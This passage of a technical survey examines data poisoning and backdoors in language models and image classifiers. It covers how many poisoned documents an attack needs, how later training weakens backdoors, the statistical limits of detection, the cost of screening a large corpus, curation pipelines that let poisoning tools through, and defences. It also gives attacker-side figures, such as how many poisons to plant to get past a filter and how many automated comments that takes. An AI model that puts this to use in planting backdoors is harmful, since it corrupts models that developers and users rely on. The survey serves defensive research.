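According to this formula, an attack on a dataset a hundred times larger needs only about three more poisons for the same success rate. The researchers warn that many other formulas fit about as well, so it is risky to use this one for much larger datasets.

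The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, affected the number of poisons needed far more than the size of the dataset did. Switching GPT-3.5 Turbo to German took 90 poisons at one learning rate and 20 at a rate sixteen times higher. The number needed is therefore "near-constant" only while the training settings stay the same, and an attacker on the web doesn't know those settings.

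### How clean training weakens a backdoor

In the two-parameter example, training on clean data never undoes the effect of the poisons. In a real network, it can disturb a backdoor, because the parameters that produce the backdoor also serve other purposes.

Souly and colleagues trained models on poisons until the language-switching backdoor worked nearly every time, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisons into the earlier data, but they could not explain why. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Some models had at first responded to phrases that resembled the trigger, but they soon stopped, so people are less likely to discover the backdoor by accident.

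Backdoors from fine-tuning faded more completely. When all the poisons came at the start, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

Training against the behaviour worked much faster. The researchers fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 such examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 reduced it almost to zero on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But these examples taught the opposite of what the attacker wanted, and a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor may not think to include them.

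### Where 250 is not enough

The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) presents as a key finding that poisoning depends on the absolute number of poisons and not on the rate, but the evidence supports only a narrower claim. The models learned a very simple behaviour, writing gibberish, in response to a phrase that clean text almost never contains, so clean data had little chance to counteract it. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and none of the 72 models had later training that might have removed the backdoor. The poisons were also conspicuous because each contained hundreds of random tokens, so a perplexity filter would have had a good chance of finding them.

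Hu and colleagues tested a harder behaviour, a backdoor that makes the model issue a command and has to survive three later stages of clean training. The 92.7% success rate reported earlier required roughly half a million poisoned documents. The table shows results for fewer poisoned documents, with a rare string as the trigger. An attack counted as successful if the finished model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

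| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoning rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
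| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |

With an everyday trigger, 250 documents also had no effect on any of the three model sizes. So 250 documents are not enough for every attack, and a more demanding one can need thousands of times as many.

These results don't show whether the harder attack depends on the count or the rate of poisons. The same 50,000 documents gave success rates from 0.6% to 20.8%, but each figure comes from a single training run. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, success rates in three runs of the largest model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so chance could explain much of the difference.

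Document counts can also mislead because documents vary in length. The poisons of Hu and colleagues averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 for those of Souly and colleagues, so 2,500 of the shorter documents contain roughly as many tokens as 250 of the longer ones. Anthropic similarly points out that an attacker who can get one page into the training data can make that page longer.

Graf and colleagues studied a third behaviour, a preference for one company over a competitor. Their poisons were short question-and-answer exchanges like those in web comments. They report poisoning rates, so the token counts given here are calculated from those rates and the size of each corpus. About 260,000 poisoned tokens raised a 65-million-parameter model's preference for the attacker's company by 9.5 percentage points. About 284,000, at a tenth of the rate, raised a 709-million-parameter model's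 preference by 11.1 points. The effects were less similar in another pair of models, each trained on 520,000 to 600,000 poisoned tokens, where the increases were 11.2 and 16.0 points. On the whole, the amount of poison predicts the effect better than the rate does.

Most of this effect disappeared after fine-tuning, especially in the larger models. At the highest rate, the remaining increase was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest, which had 1.3 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues instead found that larger models were more likely to keep the backdoor. The two studies differ in the behaviour, the poisons and the later training, so it is unclear which trend would hold for a much larger model.

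An attacker also has to plant more poisons than the attack requires, because most never reach the training data. Graf and colleagues estimate that a comment aimed at a random web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a finished corpus. To get 250 poisons in, an attacker would have to try to comment on about 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automated commenting.

### How rarity affects detection

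If an attack needs only a fixed number of poisons, they become rarer as the corpus grows but remain just as effective. In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, Donoho and Jin (2004) study how strong rare signals must be to be detectable, using a simple model that also applies to poisons.

Suppose a filter gives every document a score. Clean scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of poisons follow the same curve shifted up by $\mu$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the documents is poison, each score comes from the mixture

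$$X \sim (1-\varepsilon)\,N(0,1) + \varepsilon\,N(\mu,1)$$

The defender sees only the scores and may want to detect whether any documents are poisoned or identify which ones are. Identifying them requires a much larger shift in the scores than detecting that some exist.

To compare collections of different sizes, write $\varepsilon = n^{-\beta}$ and $\mu = \sqrt{2r\ln n}$. A larger $\beta$ means rarer poisons, and a larger $r$ means a stronger signal. The statistician Yuri Ingster found the boundary for detection. As $n$ grows, a defender can tell almost without error whether poisons exist if

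$$r > \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12, & \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34 \\ \big(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\big)^2, & \tfrac34 < \beta < 1 \end{cases}$$

Below the boundary, no test does better than guessing in the limit. *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) gives the boundaries for finding the individual signals. Finding most of them requires $r > \beta$, and finding all of them without a mistake requires $r > (1+\sqrt{1-\beta})^2$.

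For 250 poisons among a billion documents, $\varepsilon$ is 0.00000025 and $\beta$ is about 0.734. The detection boundary is then $r = 0.234$, which corresponds to a shift of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.234 \times 20.7} \approx 3.1$ standard deviations. The next table shows this shift for 250 poisons in collections of different sizes.

| Documents | To tell that poisons exist | To pick out most | To pick out all |
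|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.7 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| 100 million | 2.7 | 5.1 | 9.4 |
| 1 billion | 3.1 | 5.5 | 9.8 |
| 10 billion | 3.5 | 5.9 | 10.1 |

The thresholds for detecting the poisoning and for picking out most of the poisons rise by only about 1.8 standard deviations when the collection is 10,000 times larger. The separation required for spectral signatures grows much faster, with $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The requirement is milder here because the defender already has a score on which the poisons are shifted.

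Rarity therefore protects poisons whose scores are a few standard deviations above average, which would be easy to find if there were more of them. It doesn't by itself hide a poison with an extreme score. Real web text also contains many strange but harmless documents, so clean scores can reach values that would be almost impossible if they followed a bell curve.

### Knowing that poisons exist without finding them

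For shifts between about 3.1 and 5.5, a defender with a billion documents may be able to tell that someone has poisoned the data, but not which documents are responsible.

A short calculation explains the upper limit. By Bayes' rule, a document with score $x$ is more likely to be poison than clean if $\varepsilon e^{\mu x - \mu^2/2}$ exceeds $1-\varepsilon$. For a small $\varepsilon$, this means

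$$x > \frac{\mu}{2} + \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\mu}$$

When $\mu = \sqrt{2\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$, which is 5.5 here, the right-hand side equals $\mu$, so the cutoff is at the poisons' mean score. Half of the poisons score above it, and the defender can identify those. With a smaller shift, the cutoff is above the mean and most of the poisons score below the cutoff. The table gives the expected numbers of poisons above the cutoff.

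| Shift | Cutoff | Poisons above it | Clean documents above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 6.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 4.0 | 5.8 | 9 | 3 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 124 | 18 |
| 7.0 | 5.7 | 227 | 7 |
| 9.8 | 6.5 | 249.9 | 0.06 |

At a shift of 4, the defender would see about 12 documents above the cutoff, compared with about three in a clean collection. That is good evidence of poisoning, but 241 of the 250 poisons remain below the cutoff among the clean documents. At a shift of 3.1, the count would be almost the same as in a clean collection. The theoretical boundary applies in the limit as collections grow, so even with a billion documents, a defender would need a somewhat larger shift to detect the poisoning in practice.

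The defender does not have to know $\mu$ or $\varepsilon$ to run such a test. Donoho and Jin developed a method called higher criticism from a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many levels and takes the largest excess:

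$$\mathrm{HC} = \max_i \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\big(i/n - p_{(i)}\big)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\,(1-p_{(i)})}}$$

Here $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest p-value, where a document's p-value is the probability that a clean document would score at least as high. Donoho and Jin proved that this test succeeds everywhere above the detection boundary, but it requires the defender to know exactly how clean documents score, far out into the tail. If the expected number of high-scoring documents is uncertain, an excess of nine in a billion is weak evidence of poisoning.

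The boundary for picking out poisons gives equal weight to deleting a clean document and missing a poison. A defender who can tolerate discarding many clean documents for each poison can lower the cutoff and pick out poisons from a smaller shift.

### When the direction is unknown

So far, we have assumed that the defender has a score that is higher for poisons. If the score is computed from a model's representations, the defender must know the direction in which poisons differ from clean documents. A defender who doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's goal usually doesn't know this direction.

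Suppose each representation has 4,096 independent coordinates, all with a standard deviation of 1. The defender could ignore direction and measure each document's squared distance from the centre. For clean documents, this averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91. A shift of 5.5 in one direction adds only $5.5^2 \approx 30$, a third of a standard deviation. The poisons would have to shift by about 22 to raise the squared distance by 5.5 of its standard deviations.

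Searching for the direction creates a different problem, because a search over thousands of dimensions can find patterns that are pure chance. Any 250 clean documents score about $\sqrt{4096/250} \approx 4$ standard deviations above the rest along the line from the centre of the data towards their average, even though they have nothing in common. A billion documents contain so many groups of 250 that some will look more suspicious than the poisons.

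## Screening a trillion-token corpus

Researchers tested most of the filters described so far on fewer than a million examples, but a large language model trains on billions of documents. A filter for a corpus of that size has to use little compute per document, raise few false alarms, and measure something that distinguishes poisons from the rest of the web. Developers already filter their training data heavily, but mainly to improve text quality.

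### From web crawl to training corpus

A curation pipeline is a sequence of automatic filters that turns a raw web crawl into a training corpus. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes one that starts with 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The pipeline extracts the main text of each page, drops pages from blocked addresses, keeps the remaining pages that a classifier rates as English, and applies rules on quality and repetition. These steps left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates left 20 trillion, and further rules, such as a minimum share of lines ending in punctuation, left 15 trillion.

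The pipeline finds near-duplicates with a method called MinHash, which avoids comparing every pair of documents. It turns each run of five consecutive words into a number with a fixed scrambling function and keeps the smallest number in each document. If two documents have a share $s$ of their runs in common, their smallest numbers match with probability $s$. The pipeline repeats this with 112 functions in 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any group. The probability of that is

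$$1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

This is about 5% for documents that share half of their runs, 77% for three-quarters and over 99.9% for nine-tenths.

MinHash would remove most copies of a poison that an attacker planted many times with small changes, but not poisons worded differently from one another. FineWeb deduplicates each snapshot separately, so a page that stays online can enter the corpus again from the next snapshot.

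### What screening costs

Running a language model on a text takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training also works backwards through the network to compute gradients, which takes about four more. For a model with $P$ parameters and a corpus of $D$ tokens, scoring therefore takes about $2PD$ operations and training about $6PD$. Real training runs can take more. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured about $8.3PD$, mainly because the training software repeated some calculations to save memory.

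Suppose a defender uses a model with 1 billion parameters to score the training data of a model with 100 billion. Compared with training the large model, this costs

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{9} \times D}{6 \times 10^{11} \times D} \approx 0.3\%$$

The share doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, which cancels out. The table shows the same calculation for other methods, assuming a billion documents of 1,000 tokens each.

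| What the defender computes | Extra cost relative to training |
|---|---|
| Perplexity from a 1-billion-parameter model | 0.3% |
| Comparison of every pair of documents, using 4,096 numbers for each | 0.7% |
| Representations from a 1-billion-parameter model, including training it on the corpus | 1.3% |
| One gradient per document from the full model | 100% |
| Representations from the full model, then retraining | 133% |
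| One gradient per document at each of five checkpoints | 500% |
| A new training run without each document in turn | A billion times training |

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE use the most computation on training a model before filtering and again afterward. The statistics need far less. Computing a covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates takes about 34 million operations per document, while a 1-billion-parameter model takes 2 trillion to process 1,000 tokens. Using a small model for the representations avoids most of the computation, but a small model may not learn the same backdoor as the large one, and then its representations might not reveal the poisons.

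The compute needed for most of these steps grows in proportion to the size of the corpus. Comparing every pair of documents, as a simple version of Deep k-NN would, takes compute that grows with the square of the number of documents. This is under 1% of training compute for a billion documents but about 16% for 24 billion. Approximate search methods can avoid most of the comparisons.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* calls methods that retrain the model many times intractable for pretraining, because even one run takes a great deal of compute. Influence approximations use gradients instead, but gradients take up a lot of storage. The paper's method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, and its index of 365 million passages still occupies 87 terabytes. Without compression, the gradients of the 8-billion-parameter model for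 those passages would fill roughly 12 million terabytes. An index of 24 billion documents at TrackStar's level of compression would need about 5,700 terabytes.

Developers have already run small models over corpora of this size. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a half-billion-parameter model that labelled 23.6 billion documents, or 24 trillion tokens, by subject, type and quality in about a week on 512 graphics processors. Filtering with a small model is therefore feasible, although some other methods require too much computation.

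### Ten million false alarms

Suppose a billion documents contain 250 poisons, which was enough to create a simple backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. A filter with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 225 of the poisons and about ten million clean documents. Only about one in 44,000 flagged documents would be a poison.

In general, if a share $\varepsilon$ of the documents is poison and the true and false positive rates are $t$ and $f$, the share of flagged documents that are poisons is

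$$\frac{\varepsilon t}{\varepsilon t + (1-\varepsilon) f}$$

For half of the flagged documents to be poisons, the detector could flag only about one clean document in 4.4 million ($f \approx \varepsilon t$). *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes the same problem for detecting poisons among documents that a model looks up to answer questions. When attacks are rare, false alerts outnumber true detections unless the false positive rate is extremely low.

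Tests of filters can hide this problem because their data usually contains a much higher share of poison than a web corpus would. Furukawa and Oprea, for example, tested filters on 100 poisons mixed with 5,040 benign examples, so about 2% of the data was poison. In the billion documents above, the share is 0.000025%. A filter with the same true and false positive rates on both would flag about 80,000 times as many clean documents for each poison it found in the larger collection.

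At one minute per document, reviewing ten million documents would take more than 80 years of full-time work. A reviewer would see a poison about once every four months and would have to recognise it. Professional annotators have missed most clean-label poisons even in much smaller image collections.

Combining filters could shorten the list. If three filters had the rates above and made their mistakes independently, about 1,000 clean documents and 182 poisons would trigger all three. One person could read those in a few days. But a badly scanned book can have both high perplexity and an unusual representation, so real filters would share many false alarms.

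### Deleting instead of reviewing

A developer could delete everything the filter flags. Losing ten million documents would shrink the corpus by 1%, far less than curation pipelines already discard. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes a pipeline in which simple rules and a language filter reduce 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion, even before deduplication.

Deleting much more can improve a model. FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb filtered for educational value, keeps 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens. Small models trained on it scored 37% instead of 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 57% instead of 46% on a test of school science.

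However, the harm depends on which documents the filter deletes. Suppose a million of the billion documents are in a rare dialect, and the filter flags half of them. The overall false positive rate could still be 1%, in which case these documents would make up only 5% of the deletions, but the model would lose half its examples of the dialect. Average test scores might not show the loss. In the FineWeb experiments, the model trained on educational text was better at predicting Wikipedia and academic writing, while the model trained on the full dataset was generally better at predicting web forums and tweets in African American English.

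A filter can also unintentionally remove better data than it keeps. FineWeb first tried removing duplicates across all snapshots at once, which deleted about 90% of a snapshot from 2013. Training models on each part showed that the deleted text was better than the kept text, which contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. A developer who adds a poison filter would also need to train test models to notice such a problem.

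Setting a separate threshold for each language or subject would limit how much of any one category the filter could delete. But a few hundred poisons could dominate a small category.

Deletion with the 90% filter would leave 25 of the 250 poisons, which may be too few for the attack to work. An attacker who expects the filter can plant 2,500, so that about 250 remain. More generally, an attacker who needs $m$ poisons to survive has to plant

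$$\frac{m}{1-t}$$

For the same attack, this comes to 25,000 at a true positive rate of 99% and 250,000 at 99.9%. The formula assumes that every poison has the same chance of getting through. An attacker who can test poisons on a copy of the filter could plant only those that pass.

Ordinary curation also adds to the attacker's work. Graf and colleagues calculated their 0.13% chance that a comment ends up in a corpus by multiplying three estimates. About 3.4% of crawled pages have comments, 71.9% of comments survive text extraction, and 5.5% of the resulting pages pass the later filters. If the attacker targets only pages with comments, the chance rises to about 4%, so getting 250 poisons into the corpus would take around 6,300 comments. Another filter that caught 90% of poisons would raise that number to 63,000, which is still within the range that Graf and colleagues consider feasible with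 automated commenting.

Few of these pages failed the existing filters because of the poison. The filters passed 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments and 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues did not find significant.

### What today's pipelines let through

Some people who object to AI companies' use of web data now try to poison it. Futurism reported in January 2026 on the launch of Poison Fountain, a project that aims to sabotage the companies' models by tricking their crawlers into collecting bad data. Website operators forward crawlers' requests to the service, which responds with newly generated text or code containing deliberate errors. Others run tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages to waste their time and bandwidth.

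In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether curation pipelines remove the output of these tools. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, and three annotators checked a sample of 322 for false facts, broken logic, and nonexistent or misused programming functions. The annotators found such defects in 66.5% of the code responses and 69.6% of the text responses.

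The pipeline of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of unfiltered code from the public repository site GitHub. Of the audited Poison Fountain samples that passed, 65.2% were defective, so the pipeline barely changed the share of bad code. The researchers did not audit ordinary code in the same way, so its defect rate is unknown. StarCoder2 is trained on code repositories, not web pages, so someone would have to upload Poison Fountain's code to a repository before it could reach such a model.

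The pipeline checks for duplicates, automatically generated files, very long lines and files with too few letters or digits. It does not check whether a program works. A syntax check would not have helped much, since 99.7% of Poison Fountain's code was syntactically valid. A check for missing software libraries would not have helped either, since 3.0% of the poisoned files referred to a library that the check could not find, compared with 10.0% of files in The Stack, a large collection of real code.

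The results for text varied more. The table shows the share of documents that passed three web-text pipelines. Nepenthes is a tarpit, and C4 and DCLM, like FineWeb, are public corpora built from Common Crawl.

| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
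| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Most unfiltered pages fail because they are not in English. Poison Fountain's text mostly imitates technical documentation, so real documentation is a fairer comparison. FineWeb's pipeline removed that documentation more often than it removed the poisons. A single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter and does not check whether the text is true, accounted for 97.2% of the Poison Fountain text that the pipelines removed.

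The poisons scored well on measures of quality. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb, so a perplexity filter would tend to keep it. DCLM's quality classifier placed 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above the threshold for inclusion, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages. Changing only the punctuation of tarpit pages raised the share that passed FineWeb's pipeline from 16.4% to 91.9%.

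The pipelines were no better at detecting backdoors than at detecting these poisons, which contain scattered errors. Zhang and colleagues ran poisons from three published attacks, and clean versions of the same examples, through the same filters. The pass rates of poisoned and clean examples never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests more poisons than clean examples passed. A perplexity filter removed a few film reviews that had a rare word as the trigger, but none of the three text pipelines includes such a filter.

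Output from the tools has already reached Common Crawl. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents in its crawls from January to June 2026, all from three sites run by the tools' developers. Of these, 495 came from a Nepenthes maze, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit, and 14 from Poison Fountain. They also searched a portion of FineWeb containing more than 443 million documents and found one Nepenthes page.

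Although 564 is more than 250, these documents do not reinforce one another like the poisons in a backdoor attack. Each defect the annotators confirmed in Poison Fountain's output appeared only once in the 2,000 responses. Such errors may largely cancel out in training, as accidental label errors tend to. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the output, so its effect is unknown. Because the defects vary, a defender also can't find the poisons by searching for known examples.

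Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the signal from poisons made of gibberish or repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the claims designed to change a model's beliefs survived.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can look for factual and logical errors that simple rules miss. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the annotators' definitions and examples and asked them to label the same 322 samples. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

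$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of samples on which two reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three human annotators reached 0.92 on a version of the measure for more than two reviewers, and by majority vote they found defects in 68.0% of the samples.

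| Model | Samples flagged as defective | Agreement with humans ($\kappa$) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 38.2% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.3% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.6% | 0.48 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 63.0% | 0.56 |
| Kimi-K2 | 59.6% | 0.57 |

Some models flagged about the right number of samples but often the wrong ones. They were better at detecting nonexistent functions and false facts than broken logic and misused functions, which can be hard to spot without understanding the whole document. All six models are older or cheaper than the strongest ones available in November 2026, and the researchers did not adjust the instructions to improve the results, so a better reviewer is probably possible.

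A stronger reviewer would also need more computation. Having a 100-billion-parameter model read the entire corpus would take a third of the computation needed to train a model of that size on it. Reading only the 1% of documents flagged by a lightweight filter would take about 0.3% of the training computation. But if the reviewer wrongly flagged one in ten of those ten million clean documents, a million false alarms would remain.

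Models tend to agree more on a document's subject than on its correctness. *Essential-Web v1.0* compared the labels of a 32-billion-parameter model with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agreement was 0.88 for broad subject and 0.52 for technical correctness. The small model that labelled the full corpus scored higher on correctness, at 0.72, but these figures measure agreement with other models, which may share its mistakes.

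Even a perfect error detector would miss poisons that contain no errors, such as the harmless biographical details that gave a model a Hitler persona. It would also flag many honest documents that contain mistakes.

### Why filtering by topic is easier

Filtering works much better when the defender knows which subject to remove. O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning about biology that could be relevant to weapons, using less dangerous knowledge as a stand-in. Nearly 92% of the 410 million pretraining documents contained fewer than two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, and these documents stayed in the corpus. The researchers either deleted the rest or used a small classifier to decide which of them to delete.

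The most thorough version of the filter added 0.83% to the training computation, about two-thirds of it for preparing examples for the classifier. On two test sets, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents. Between 42% and 56% of the documents it flagged were irrelevant, but deleting them did little harm. Filtering reduced the model's score on a multiple-choice test of the unwanted knowledge from 43% to between 34% and 37%, compared with 25% for guessing. Its average score on general tests stayed within two percentage points of the unfiltered model's.

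O'Brien and colleagues had thousands of labelled papers on the subject, while a defender against poisoning usually has no confirmed poisons to learn from. The researchers who wrote those papers also had no reason to avoid the usual technical terms. An attacker can choose any subject and wording that produces the desired effect, so there may be no equivalent list of terms.

The false alarms were also easier to tolerate, because they were mostly about biology and the researchers could test how much the model had lost. A general outlier filter may delete rare documents on any subject, including subjects nobody thought to test.

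Missing 2% of the documents also matters less when the target is a technical field, if learning one takes many more examples than learning a simple backdoor. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well against precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus. They suspect it works less well against tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to follow harmful requests, which a model can show without specialised knowledge. Many backdoors are more like these tendencies, since writing gibberish or switching to German after a trigger requires no knowledge that a developer would want to remove.

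## Whether poisons can be told from ordinary data in principle

Poisons, unlike a topic such as biology, may have no general description that a filter could use. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that an attacker's trigger may be indistinguishable from features the data already contained.

### Hats and tennis balls

Their argument has four steps:

1. A trigger is a feature of the input that a model has learned to associate with an answer, just as it associates whiskers with cats.
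2. Ordinary data contain features that work as triggers even though nobody planted them.
3. Nothing in a dataset marks which of its features an attacker planted.
4. Any method for finding planted features therefore has to assume something about ordinary data or about the attack.

Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and kept the label "cat". Models trained on the result were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. A cat in a hat is unusual, but the label is right, so a reviewer has little reason to delete the picture.

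Even when a model is trained on the unaltered ImageNet dataset, with no poison, adding a small tennis ball to another picture can make it answer "tennis ball", which is one of the dataset's classes. Similarly, adding antlers to a picture makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to answer "deer".

Such natural backdoors are common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports 315 of them in 56 models downloaded from the internet, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one image classifier give the same wrong answer for 93.8% of ImageNet's validation images. Adding the word "tomatoes" reversed another model's classification of 90% of film reviews. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) found that objects in a public photograph collection can serve as effective triggers,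 so an attacker does not need to invent one.

The hats are weaker evidence than the tennis ball, because Khaddaj and colleagues describe the edited pictures as only somewhat realistic, and a detector of edited images might find them. But suppose that in one case fifty people each upload a real photograph of their cat in a hat, and in another an attacker uploads the same fifty photographs. The dataset is identical in both cases, so any filter that receives only the dataset, however good, must treat the photographs the same way. Deleting them produces fifty false positives in the first case, and keeping them misses fifty poisons in the second.

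This reasoning applies only to attackers who use material that could have occurred naturally, and that restriction limits what they can train a model to do. For example, training on ordinary web pages doesn't make a language model write gibberish after a particular phrase.

### Does it matter who planted the feature?

Identical datasets produce the same model, apart from chance differences in training. A defender who cares only about the model's behaviour should therefore treat the two sets of cat photographs alike, since a model that detects a cat wherever there is a hat is faulty in either case. Researchers took this approach in the study of natural backdoors. They retrained models to resist many kinds of triggers, which removed the backdoors they studied and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

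The source of a trigger still matters because an attacker knows the trigger and intends to use it, while a natural trigger does no harm until somebody discovers it. The same attacker may also have planted other poisons. And an association that an attacker invented may be false outside the dataset, in which case the model loses nothing useful without it. By contrast, deleting every tennis ball from the dataset would leave the model unable to recognise one. A defender can't make these distinctions from the pictures alone and has to know who uploaded them or how often cats wear hats elsewhere.

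Natural triggers also cause false alarms in detectors that examine finished models. *DeBackdoor* (2025) assumes that a backdoored model has a trigger with a high attack success rate. In tests with patches of up to 10 by 10 pixels, its detection accuracy dropped for models that read handwritten digits. Patches that large can act as natural triggers on such small images.

### The assumptions behind existing defences

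Khaddaj and colleagues sort earlier defences by the assumptions on which they depend. Each assumption gives an attacker something to violate.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisons and clean examples separate in a model's representations | Adaptive attacks mix them |
| The trigger has a limited size or a particular shape | A hat can be large and still look natural |
| Poisons don't improve accuracy on clean examples | Some clean-label poisons do |
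| The features a model needs all occur in more examples than an attacker can plant | Many useful features are rare |

The last assumption supports defences that guarantee a correct answer as long as the number of poisons stays below a limit. In practice, that limit must be small for the model to remain accurate.

### Looking for the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one that follows the attack's success. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, let $g(k)$ be the average output of models on examples with a certain feature when exactly $k$ training examples have that feature. The output is the margin by which a model favours the example's given label. The strength of the feature is then

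$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

Adding one picture of a rare dog breed to the training data can noticeably improve a model's recognition of that breed, while adding one more picture with sky in it changes little.

Without poisons, the model rarely gives the attacker's label to an input with the trigger, so $g(0)$ is low. If the attack works with $p$ poisons, $g(p)$ is high, so $g$ must rise by an average of $(g(p)-g(0))/p$ per poison. Khaddaj and colleagues add that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to remove the planted feature first.

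That reply is only partly convincing. An attacker doesn't need the best possible trigger, and Qi and colleagues deliberately weaken the trigger in their adaptive attacks. The rare dog breed is also a strong feature by this definition, but the model learns something true from its pictures. In a clean dataset, a search for the strongest feature may pick out such pictures.

The detector works as follows:

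1. Train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data, and record every network's output on each example.
2. Use these records to estimate $W_{ij}$, the amount by which including example $i$ in training raises the output on example $j$.
3. For a guessed number of poisons $p$, look for the group $G$ of $p$ examples that maximises

$$\sum_{i \in G}\sum_{j \in G} W_{ij} \;-\; \frac{p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \in G} W_{ij}$$

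4. Repeat the search from 1,000 random starting points for each of several values of $p$, and give a high score to examples that often appear in the resulting groups.
5. Remove the 10% of examples with the highest scores and train a new model.

The first sum measures how strongly the group's members support one another, and the second subtracts the support that a random group of the same size would provide. The method looks for a group of examples with a large joint influence, and the defender doesn't need to have seen a misclassified input to use it. Khaddaj and colleagues proved that the best group is exactly the set of poisons if the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a sufficient margin and the estimates in $W$ are accurate. But finding the best group is computationally infeasible in general, so they used an approximate search, which the proof doesn't cover.

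The detector was tested on eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The table shows the accuracy of retrained models on test images with the trigger, so higher is better. Inverse self-paced learning is an earlier defence that assumes poisons don't help with clean examples.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | No defence | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
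| Mislabelled | 1.5% | 19.9% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Mislabelled | 5% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Mislabelled | 1.5% | 49.6% | 78.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| Mislabelled | 5% | 10.7% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Label-consistent | 1.5% | 75.6% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| Label-consistent | 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Trigger on unaltered images | 5% | 71.7% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
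| Trigger on unaltered images | 10% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The new detector was the only defence that worked well in all eight tests, although inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in the first six. Activation clustering and SPECTRE helped little in most of them. The new detector lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

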